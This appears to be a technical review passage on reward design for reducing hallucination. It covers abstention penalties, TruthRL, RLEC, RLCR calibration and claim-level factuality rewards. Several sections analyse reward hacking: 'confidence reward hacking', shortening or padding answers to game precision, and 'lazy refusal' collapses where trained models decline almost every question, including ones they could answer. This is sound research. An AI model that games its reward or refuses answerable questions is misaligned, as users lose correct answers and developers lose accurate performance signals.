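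Song, Shi and Zhao named the effect in the title of their 2025 paper, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. It was large when Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a right-or-wrong reward instead of SFT. The model's average accuracy without documents rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, but its hallucination rate rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. It had declined to answer about 15% of the questions before training and declined none afterward. On balance, roughly a third of those abstentions became right answers and two thirds became wrong ones.

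Right-or-wrong training does not always increase hallucination. When the same model could read retrieved documents, it also stopped abstaining after training, but its average hallucination rate fell from 54.1% to 47.7% because accuracy rose by more than 14 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose both with and without retrieved documents.

### An error penalty sets a confidence threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns +1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. On average, answering then earns

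q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is greater than 0, the reward for declining, when q > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with λ = 9 it is 90%. A developer who wants a threshold of t can set λ = t/(1 − t).

The table shows what is lost by applying the penalty, using four invented questions that a model has a 95%, 80%, 60% and 30% chance of answering correctly. The last two columns give expected shares out of all four questions.

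| Penalty λ | Threshold | Questions answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 59% | 16% |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 44% | 6% |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 24% | 1% |

The penalty of 9 nearly eliminates wrong answers, but the model no longer answers a question it would get right 80% of the time. The best row depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) point out that an ideal model's accuracy on the questions it answers is at least λ/(1 + λ), since it answers only when its chance of being right is at least that high. This holds only if the model's own uncertainty matches its true chance of being right and if training produces exactly the behaviour that earns the most reward.

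With λ = 1, the Nobel rollouts have a mean reward of −0.375. The Fosse answers get an advantage of +1.60, the Murakami answers −0.73 and "I don't know" +0.44, so training also makes declining more likely. If five rollouts had named Fosse and two Murakami, the mean would have been positive and "I don't know" would have got an advantage of −0.44. The same reward can therefore encourage the model to decline questions it usually gets wrong and discourage it from declining those it usually gets right.

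### TruthRL: three rewards instead of two

Wei and colleagues call this method TruthRL. It is GRPO with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies up to 50 web pages per question. They tested the models on CRAG and on three question sets not used in training, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Most questions in NaturalQuestions need a single fact, while those in HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several. A larger Llama model graded the answers.

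They compared TruthRL with several other ways of training the same models:

- *SFT* on the reference answers.
- *R-Tuning*, an earlier method that teaches abstention by example. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model answers each training question 256 times. If every answer is wrong, "I don't know" replaces the reference answer, and the developer then runs SFT.
- *Rejection sampling fine-tuning* (RFT), which trains on the model's own reasoning. It uses reasoning that led to the right answer or, on questions the model never got right, reasoning that ended in "I don't know".
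- *RLHF*, and *RLKF*, a reinforcement learning method that trains models to refuse questions they cannot answer.
- *Binary reward*, which is TruthRL with −1 for "I don't know" as well as for wrong answers.

The results for Llama on CRAG with retrieved pages were as follows. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
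| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| SFT | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 51% |
| RFT | 45.1% | 48.8% | 6.1% | 48% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 59% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% | 57% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 62% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

The binary reward produced the most right answers. TruthRL produced 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method got right, the TruthRL model declined to answer 84.5% of the time, while the models trained with SFT and with the binary reward answered nearly all of them wrongly.

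Without documents, the models knew less and had to decline more. These are averages over the four test sets:

| Training | Llama right | Llama wrong | Qwen right | Qwen wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| RLKF | 24.9% | 34.7% | 16.5% | 39.1% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

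Llama gave about one fewer correct answer per 100 questions after TruthRL training and twelve fewer after R-Tuning. With R-Tuning, its accuracy on the questions it still answered stayed at about 37%, so it seems to have learned to decline more often without learning which questions to decline. TruthRL raised this accuracy to 60%. Qwen did become somewhat more selective after R-Tuning, but it declined nearly four in five questions.

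The difference was clearest outside factual questions. Before training, Llama solved 83.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and declined to answer 91.3%. After TruthRL, it solved 84.6% and declined to answer 2.7%.

Wei and colleagues measured success mainly by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This is also the average reward in TruthRL training, so the measure favours TruthRL over methods that optimize something else. But the individual shares of right and wrong answers do not depend on this choice of measure, and TruthRL's hallucination rate on CRAG was 18.2% and 20.2% when two other models judged the answers.

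They also varied the reward for "I don't know". If declining earns u while right and wrong answers still earn +1 and −1, the model should answer when its probability of being right, q, is above (1 + u)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. With these rewards, Llama declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the CRAG questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 68%, 74% and 76%. Both rates rose with the threshold, as predicted, but by less than the threshold did.

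Wei and colleagues also tried a more elaborate reward, which gave +1 for "I don't know" on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but the hallucination rate on CRAG rose from 19.4% to 21.9%. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned. Offline training was also weaker than TruthRL. With documents, DPO on pairs that ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer left Llama's average hallucination rate at 51.1%, compared with 18.8% for TruthRL. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs lowered the rate to 31.7% in the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

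The quality of the answer checker mattered more than any of these refinements. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that graded rollouts with a simple rule-based program, the trained model declined about 96% of the CRAG questions and got none right. A checker that rejects correct answers lowers the effective q, and once that falls below 50%, declining every question becomes the best policy.

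### How GRPO erases the penalty

A developer who wants a more cautious model might expect to get one by raising λ from 1 to 9. With GRPO, much of that change disappears before it reaches the parameters. He and colleagues show why. Suppose a group of rollouts contains only two reward values, r_H and r_L, and a share ρ of the rollouts gets the higher one. The standard deviation is then (r_H − r_L)√(ρ(1 − ρ)). Dividing by it cancels the gap between the rewards and leaves

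A_H = √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and A_L = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

Neither depends on λ. For a group with 2 right answers and 6 wrong ones, the advantages are:

| λ | Mean reward | GRPO: right, wrong | Mean subtracted only: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | +1.73, −0.58 | +1.5, −0.5 |
| 3 | −2.0 | +1.73, −0.58 | +3.0, −1.0 |
| 9 | −6.5 | +1.73, −0.58 | +7.5, −2.5 |

These GRPO advantages equal those in the Nobel example with no penalty. A group that contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keeps some of the information. In the Nobel group, increasing λ from 1 to 9 raises the advantage of "I don't know" from +0.44 to +1.15. But He and colleagues found that groups with all three outcomes were rare in training and became rarer, while groups in which every rollout earned the same reward came to dominate.

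Che and colleagues also find that λ can lose its effect when a model already declines most of the time. If only one of eight rollouts contains an answer, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever λ is. Answering therefore becomes more likely on average whenever q is above 50%. A developer who chose λ = 9 to get a 90% threshold would then train the model to answer even questions it gets right only 60% of the time.

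TruthRL mostly avoids this problem because its λ is 1, the same penalty that GRPO substitutes. Losing the chosen penalty matters more when one model has to work at several levels of caution. Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), a method from Jiayun Wu and colleagues, puts a randomly chosen confidence target p in each training prompt and sets the error penalty to p/(1 − p). They found that the target made little difference to the hallucination rate, and attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds. A replication by He and colleagues had the same result, and doubling the group size from 8 to 16 rollouts did not fix it.

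### Training one model for many confidence targets

He and colleagues' own method, RLEC, also states the target p in the prompt but changes how training uses the rewards:

1. *Advantages.* RLEC subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a higher penalty produces a larger update.
2. *Bounded penalty.* Without the division, prompts with high targets dominate training, since p/(1 − p) is 9 at a target of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − p)^b. Because they all shrink by the same factor, the threshold stays at p. With b = 1 and a target of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9.
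3. *Schedule.* The exponent b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. With b = 1 throughout, the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 at every target, and the model did not learn to tell the targets apart. With b = 0 throughout, it learned early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA questions with some of the relevant passages removed. The tests covered mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The ERT and TruthRL models barely changed with the target.

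So the smaller model responded to the target of 0.9 but missed it by about nine points. The larger model came much closer. He and colleagues report that its average shortfall over ten targets from 0 to 0.9 was 0.001 on all test questions pooled. Even if the whole shortfall came from the 0.9 target, pooled accuracy there would have been about 88% or more.

Pooled results hide large differences between tests. The larger model met every target on GSM8K. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions without documents, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 0.368, compared with 0.45 for a model that is always wrong. A user who asked for 90% accuracy on obscure facts would not get it.

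RLEC did better on the AIME mathematics problems, where He and colleagues varied the target accuracy in steps of 0.01. Accuracy generally met or exceeded the target, and the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones. They trained each configuration only once, so small differences between versions of RLEC mean little. A fixed b of 0.5 gave a slightly smaller pooled shortfall than the schedule (0.008 against 0.013), but they chose the schedule because the model trained with it answered more questions correctly when it had to answer all of them.

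### The predicted collapse into refusing everything

Removing the division does not remove every danger. Che and colleagues prove that in a simplified model, training with an error penalty can lead to refusing every question, including those the model would get right. Their proof needs three conditions together:

- Answering every question loses score on average, which means that the average q is below λ/(1 + λ).
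- The decision to answer depends on parameters that all questions share and on an internal signal with a limited range. Lowering the tendency to answer one question then lowers it for others.
- Declining is an action that the model samples during training.

Write the probability of answering as σ(v), where v is a raw score and σ is the function from the DPO loss. For one question, the training signal on v is

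σ′(v) · [ (1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀) ]

v₀ is the starting model's score and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time.

This factor multiplies both the reward signal and the KL penalty's pull towards the starting model, so both weaken together. Intuitively, a model that almost never answers almost never samples a right answer, so training provides little evidence that answering would be rewarded.

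If every question had its own v, this would do little harm, because v would rise on the questions with a high q and fall on the others. But questions share parameters, so training on one also changes v on others. In one simulation, Che and colleagues used questions with q of 0.9 or 0.2, and an average of 0.55. With λ = 4.5 the threshold is 82%, so the model should answer the easier questions. Answering earns an average of +0.45 on an easy question but loses 3.4 on a hard one, and these losses lower the shared tendency to answer. The best policy with a strong internal signal would have answered 46.9% of the questions, but the trained policy answered none. With λ = 1 the threshold is below the average q, and the policy did not collapse.

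The collapse is hard to see from the reward alone. If a model starts with a negative average reward and ends up refusing every question, its average rises to zero, which looks like progress. The developer also has to track coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

Che and colleagues then tested real language models on short factual questions. They restricted the first token to two options, one that began an answer and one that refused. On 500 questions that Qwen2.5 1.5B could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates, in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the harder questions and the median stayed at 1.000, which shows that the penalties on the hard questions had made the model refuse the easy ones.

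A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more updates, then recovered to a median probability of answering of 1.0. The theory allows for such recoveries but predicts that they happen very late.

Che and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their mathematical result does not cover an ordinary transformer, in which the same parameters decide whether to answer and what to say. Their experiments used ordinary transformers, but with a forced choice at the first token, and nobody has tested the prediction on free-form refusals. They also built the training mixtures so that answering every question would lose points, and both models they tested come from the same family.

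TruthRL's stable runs are the obvious counterexample. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because answering probably earned a positive score on average when the models had documents. This explanation fits Llama's results on CRAG before training, when it got 48.8% of questions right and 43.5% wrong. The results without documents fit less well. Qwen started with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, so answering lowered its average score, at least on the test questions. Yet after TruthRL it still answered about a third of them and was right on 74% of those. This may be because TruthRL's models reason before deciding whether to answer, so they can use more information about each question than a model that decides at the first token.

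### Abstention in search agents

A search agent is a model that writes its own search queries and reads the results before answering. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained such agents from Qwen2.5 7B. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and declining to answer earned a small fixed amount. They observed a collapse without any special first token.

With no reward for declining, the agent reached 49.3% accuracy. With a reward of 0.05, it declined 99.9% of the questions, although declining should have been worthwhile only when its chance of being right was below 5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "lazy refusal", since declining is much easier than a multi-step search. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributed. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, and the division scales up the 0.05 gap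 between them, so the resulting advantages are as large as those from a much bigger gap.

Agents that had first learned to search through SFT did not collapse in this way, although a fixed reward of 0.2 for declining to answer lowered their accuracy from 55.2% to 48.8%. Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, sets the reward for declining separately for each question. It measures how often a model trained without abstention gets the question right and calls this rate p, with a minimum of 0.05. The reward for declining is 1 − p^γ. With γ = 0.2, this is 0.02 for a question the model gets right 90% of the time and 0.45 for one it almost never gets right. A further term lowers the reward if the agent declines more often than expected across a batch, and raises it if the agent declines too rarely.

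With SFT first and γ = 0.2, the agent answered 52.9% of questions correctly and 27.9% incorrectly, and declined the rest. With the fixed reward of 0.2, the share of wrong answers was about the same (27.3%), but the share of right answers was four percentage points lower. The method needs an extra pass over the training questions to estimate p. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may teach agents to decline more often on topics their training data covers poorly, such as minority cultures.

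### Always answering, with a stated confidence

The collapse can happen only if the model is allowed to decline during training. Che and colleagues therefore recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and deciding which answers to withhold only at deployment. A simple program can then replace an answer with "I don't know" if its stated confidence is below a chosen threshold.

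Damani, Puri and colleagues introduced a reward for this in 2025, in a method called RLCR. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is

r = y − (c − y)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade probability forecasts. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward changes with the stated confidence c at a rate of 2(q − c), so it is highest when c = q. The expected reward is then q², which increases as the model's answers improve.

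For example, take a model that names Fosse correctly 25% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.36 |

The model could also give an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, and earn exactly 0. An honest attempt earns more, 0.06 on average, but only because the reward includes y. With the Brier score alone, an honest attempt earns −0.19 on average, so the wrong answer scores higher.

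Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking* and tested how often it happens. Doubling the weight of the Brier term makes an honest attempt worth q(2q − 1) on average, which is negative when q is below 50%. The model should then give up on hard questions and keep trying on easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards on HotpotQA questions with two source passages removed at random. Accuracy by difficulty was:

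| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double Brier weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right or wrong, plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model lost proportionally more accuracy on the harder questions, as the calculation predicts. Some of the models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double Brier weight had almost no effect on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. A flawed reward can therefore look safe on the data a developer happens to use.

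Using a different approach, Che and colleagues similarly find that the correctness term should carry more weight than the Brier term. If the weights are equal, as in RLCR, a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets no signal to improve. Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest that RLCR rarely gets stuck this way, since its accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training on most of their data. Conversely, one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues prove to be unhackable still cut accuracy on the easy problems of one mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

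They also show that developers can choose whether a model's remaining errors lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Some rewards that satisfy the theory penalize overstated confidence more than understated confidence, and others do the reverse. The trained models mostly erred in the predicted direction, and training on right-or-wrong rewards alone produced the most overconfident models.

A stated confidence and an error penalty are more closely related than they look. Suppose the deployed system answers only when c is at least p, and scores 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. This is the penalty rule with target p, rescaled. He and colleagues prove that adding up this score over all targets from 0 to 1 gives half the RLCR reward:

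∫₀ᶜ (y − p) dp = cy − c²/2 = ½ [ y − (c − y)² ]

RLCR therefore trains for all thresholds at once, whereas RLEC trains for one threshold per prompt. He et al. compared the two methods. The figures below pool all the test questions. *Forced accuracy* is the share of questions the model gets right when it has to answer all of them, and the score is the rescaled rule averaged over ten targets.

| Model and training | Forced accuracy | Average shortfall | Score |
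|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, right-or-wrong reward | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4 billion, RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4 billion, RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion, right-or-wrong reward | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30 billion, RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

RLCR's shortfall of 0.090 at the smaller size is probably misleading. He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing at a given target, so a model that declined every question at the 0.9 target but met all the other targets would have a shortfall of exactly 0.090. The smaller RLCR model may never have given a confidence as high as 90%. RLCR was ahead on the score at the smaller size, and RLEC was ahead at the larger.

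The choice also depends on how people will use the model. RLCR leaves the threshold to a separate program, and the model that He and colleagues trained stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so no one can set the threshold more finely than that. Wei and colleagues object that every false answer still reaches readers if the program is missing or they ignore the confidence. With RLEC or TruthRL, the model itself withholds the answer.

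On SimpleQA-Verified and AA-Omniscience, the two tests of recalled facts, every model that He and colleagues compared scored below 0, the score for refusing every question. They trained on mathematics and questions about supplied passages, but not on questions that relied on memory alone. Wei and colleagues trained on factual questions, and their method, TruthRL, brought the average share of right answers above that of wrong ones for both of their main models when they answered without documents. The two teams used different tests and penalties, but the contrast suggests that a model learns when to decline mainly for the kind of question it trains on.

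## Long answers: rewarding factual accuracy across many claims

A short answer is right, wrong or a refusal, and the developer can set a reward for each. A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, and the developer has to score them all with one number. The obvious choice is factual precision, the share of claims that a verifier supports, but a model can raise that share by writing less.

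Suppose a model describes a historical figure in 24 claims, of which 18 are true and 6 are false. Training could change the answer in several ways:

| Version of the answer | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 6 | 75% |
| Only the false claims removed | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Cut to five safe claims | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Original plus 26 true claims about a side topic | 44 | 6 | 88% |

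The answer with 18 true claims and the one with five have the same precision. Cutting down to five claims is also easier to learn than removing only the false ones, because the model just needs five claims that it nearly always gets right. To remove only the false claims, it needs some internal signal of which ones are false. Padding also raises precision, as the last row shows.

### Preference pairs ranked by factual accuracy

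Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO to train on long answers without human labels:

1. Llama 1 7B wrote ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people. It also wrote six answers to each of six questions about 200 medical conditions.
2. A critic gave each answer a truthfulness score, averaged over its claims.
3. Every two answers to the same prompt formed a pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred and ties dropped. Ten biographies give 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave up to 13,320.
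4. DPO trained the model on the pairs.

They tried two critics. The first, FActScore, used GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and a fine-tuned Llama model to check them against Wikipedia. The second worked without reference documents. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 7B answered it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer became the claim's score. The questions have to be specific. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could draw answers split between "cello" and "basketball", which would make the model look unsure of his instrument, so the question has to ask which instrument he plays. Because the score depends only on how often the answers agree, this critic also gives a high score to a false claim that the model repeats consistently.

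Compared with Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback, Tian and colleagues' method cut the share of false claims by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions. The people and medical conditions in the test were not in the training data. Tian and colleagues also counted claims, which shows whether a model has only become briefer. Training on the FActScore pairs was the only method that produced more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than SFT on both tasks. The method using the document-free critic narrowly failed to do so.

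In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied general instructions rather than narrow tasks such as biographies and medical questions. They argue that ordinary training for helpfulness encourages long, detailed responses and therefore hallucination. Their experiments showed that DPO aimed only at factuality can affect how well a model follows instructions, so they built both goals into SFT and DPO. The resulting models gave less detail on unfamiliar subjects. A short answer about an obscure person may contain everything the model reliably knows, so giving less detail is a fault only when the model drops claims it would have got right.

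Both projects trained on text the model had written itself. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that fine-tuning a model on facts it has stored only weakly makes it fail questions it could otherwise answer. This result is close to Gekhman and colleagues' and supports training on a model's own text.

### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

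Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used claim checking as a reward for GRPO. They had found that models trained to reason at length make more false claims than comparable models. Averaged over six tests of long answers, precision was 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5 32B, and 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning that rewards mathematics and code but not facts.

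GRPO needs fast scoring, so a rewritten version of VeriScore extracts and checks claims in parallel. This cut the time per response from about two minutes to under five seconds. But the faster checker ran on 32 H100 GPUs, while the rest of GRPO training used 40.

Their reward for an answer y is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · 1[y beats y_ref]

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The last term adds μ if a judge model prefers the answer over one from the starting model. The judge is the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, which writes its own answer to the question before comparing the two. Output in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

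The relevance term addresses a failure in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details about his work were not readily available, and that it could discuss immigration law instead. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it barely addressed the question.

Here is the reward for three versions of the historical answer. The last two columns use μ = 0.1, assuming that the judge prefers both 18-fact versions to the reference answer but rejects the short one.

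| Version | F/(T + 1) | Full reward, λ = 0.01 | Full reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| Only the false claims removed | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Cut to five claims | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

Removing only the false claims is clearly the best option, but a model that can't identify them has to either leave them in or cut heavily. With λ = 0.01, those two options get almost the same reward, and with λ = 0.1, leaving the errors in gets more. The detail weight therefore determines how many errors the developer will accept in exchange for extra facts.

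The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 7,000 synthetic questions, 3,000 for SFT and 4,000 for DPO or GRPO. For SFT they kept the most precise of ten answers, and for DPO they paired answers of similar length that differed in precision by more than ten percentage points. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. The averages over the six tests were:

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model |
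|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO was about as precise as GRPO and kept more supported claims than the starting model, yet GPT-4o usually preferred the starting model's answers. A claim count alone would have missed this loss of quality. Much of the difference comes from the reward, because the DPO pairs reflected only precision. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran GRPO with different parts of the reward, they got these results:

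| GRPO reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The relevance term worked as intended, raising the win rate by about 11 points while slightly lowering precision. The evidence for the detail term is weaker. It was meant to stop answers from shrinking, but they didn't shrink without it, and the main model was trained with λ set to 0. One reason they didn't shrink may be the "+1" in the precision term, which avoids division by zero but also favours longer answers. An answer with five claims, all true, scores 0.83, while one with 18, all true, scores 0.95. Without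 the relevance term, the detail term led to more general statements that were true but less relevant, which raised both precision and the claim count.

Some of this may remain in the main model. On a set of especially hard prompts, its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and its supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, but its win rate was 47.1%. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have learned that many obscure facts from a few thousand questions, so it probably switched to making easier claims. VeriScore was also used for both the reward and the test, although with different underlying models, and no humans checked the results.

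### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues removed partial credit. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and stored web pages, and 0 otherwise. The verifier is instructed to count a wrong date, name or cause as an error, but not an omission, a paraphrase or a reasonable inference.

The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to select prompts whose responses contained checkable facts, and discarded any prompt for which they had found fewer than three pages. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using eight rollouts for each of 16 prompts per update. A typical run lasted 2,000 updates and so required about 256,000 verdicts.

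The next table gives hallucination rates for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the rate is the share of claims without support. The questions in WildHallucinations cover people, places and technical subjects, including rare ones.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average, long answers | Average, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| SFT | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
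| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| GRPO, judge's quality rating | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 27.6% |

The long-answer result in the paper's introduction, a fall from 76.2% to 45.8%, covers only biographies. The average over both tests fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The binary reward and VeriScore had almost the same results on WildHallucinations, so the binary reward's advantage came from biographies and short answers. For Qwen3-4B, the long-answer average fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with the binary reward and to 46.9% with VeriScore. Rewarding a judge's overall impression increased false claims in long answers for both models.

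Brevity accounts for only part of the gain on biographies. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. In the historical example, this would be close to removing only the false claims. The counts don't show whether the correct claims are the same ones as before.

For short answers, the reward is 1 for either a correct answer or "I don't know". Declining therefore never scores lower than answering, and only the KL penalty keeps the model answering. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by about 18 points on PopQA, to 40.2%, and by 11.5 points on GPQA, to 60.9%. When told to guess every time, it was about as accurate as before training (20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA, and 48.8% against 48.2% on GPQA), so it had not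 forgotten the answers it withheld.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also ran ten tests of general usefulness, covering instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding. Here are the scores for Qwen3-8B, with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two tests in which a judge compares open-ended answers, shown separately:

| Training | Average of ten tests | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 54.7 | 18.7 |
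| SFT | 61.2 | 55.7 | 17.4 |
| DPO | 61.2 | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| GRPO, judge's quality rating | 60.6 | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 59.6 | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 62.2 | 53.9 | 17.9 |

The AlpacaEval losses of 22.8% and 1.4% mentioned earlier are relative changes, equal to 12.5 points for VeriScore and 0.8 for the binary reward. The difference was narrower with the smaller model, where VeriScore lowered the score by 3.3 points and the binary reward raised it by 1.3. The binary reward lowered the smaller model's average over the ten tests from 58.7 to 58.2.

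These comparisons give the binary reward some advantages. Chen, Asai and colleagues don't mention a relevance term in their description of the VeriScore baseline, though such a term prevented much of the damage in the Llama experiments. They also stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 updates because further training harmed general skills. The SFT and DPO baselines used the share of correct claims instead of the binary verdict, because all the sampled answers to many prompts received the same verdict, which made building training data from it inefficient.

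### What all-or-nothing scoring leaves open to gaming

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary reward is hard to game because it gives no partial credit for changes of style. Their argument is convincing for padding, because adding 26 true claims to the historical answer leaves its reward at 0 as long as the verifier catches at least one of the six errors.

The argument doesn't rule out gaming the reward by shortening answers, because the five-claim answer earns the full reward of 1. In the paper's tests with a KL penalty of β = 0.001, the model produced very short answers, which lowered its AlpacaEval score. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this, so the resistance to gaming comes partly from the penalty. The main 8-billion-parameter run also used 0.001 but had no such drop in score, so the problem may depend on the model.

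Even an ideal KL penalty would allow some shortening. Under the best policy, two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the starting model, but long answers pass less often because they contain more claims that could be wrong. Suppose a model writes 20 claims in 95% of its answers and five in the rest, and each claim is true 90% of the time, independently. Then 12% of the long answers and 59% of the short ones are free of errors. Keeping only the error-free answers would raise the share of short ones from 5% to 20%.

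A binary score is also not enough by itself. Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cutoff of 0.5, but the result still depended on style and reduced general quality. When they rewarded the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, the model made true but less relevant statements. When the same verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Only combining a whole-answer check with a binary score worked well.

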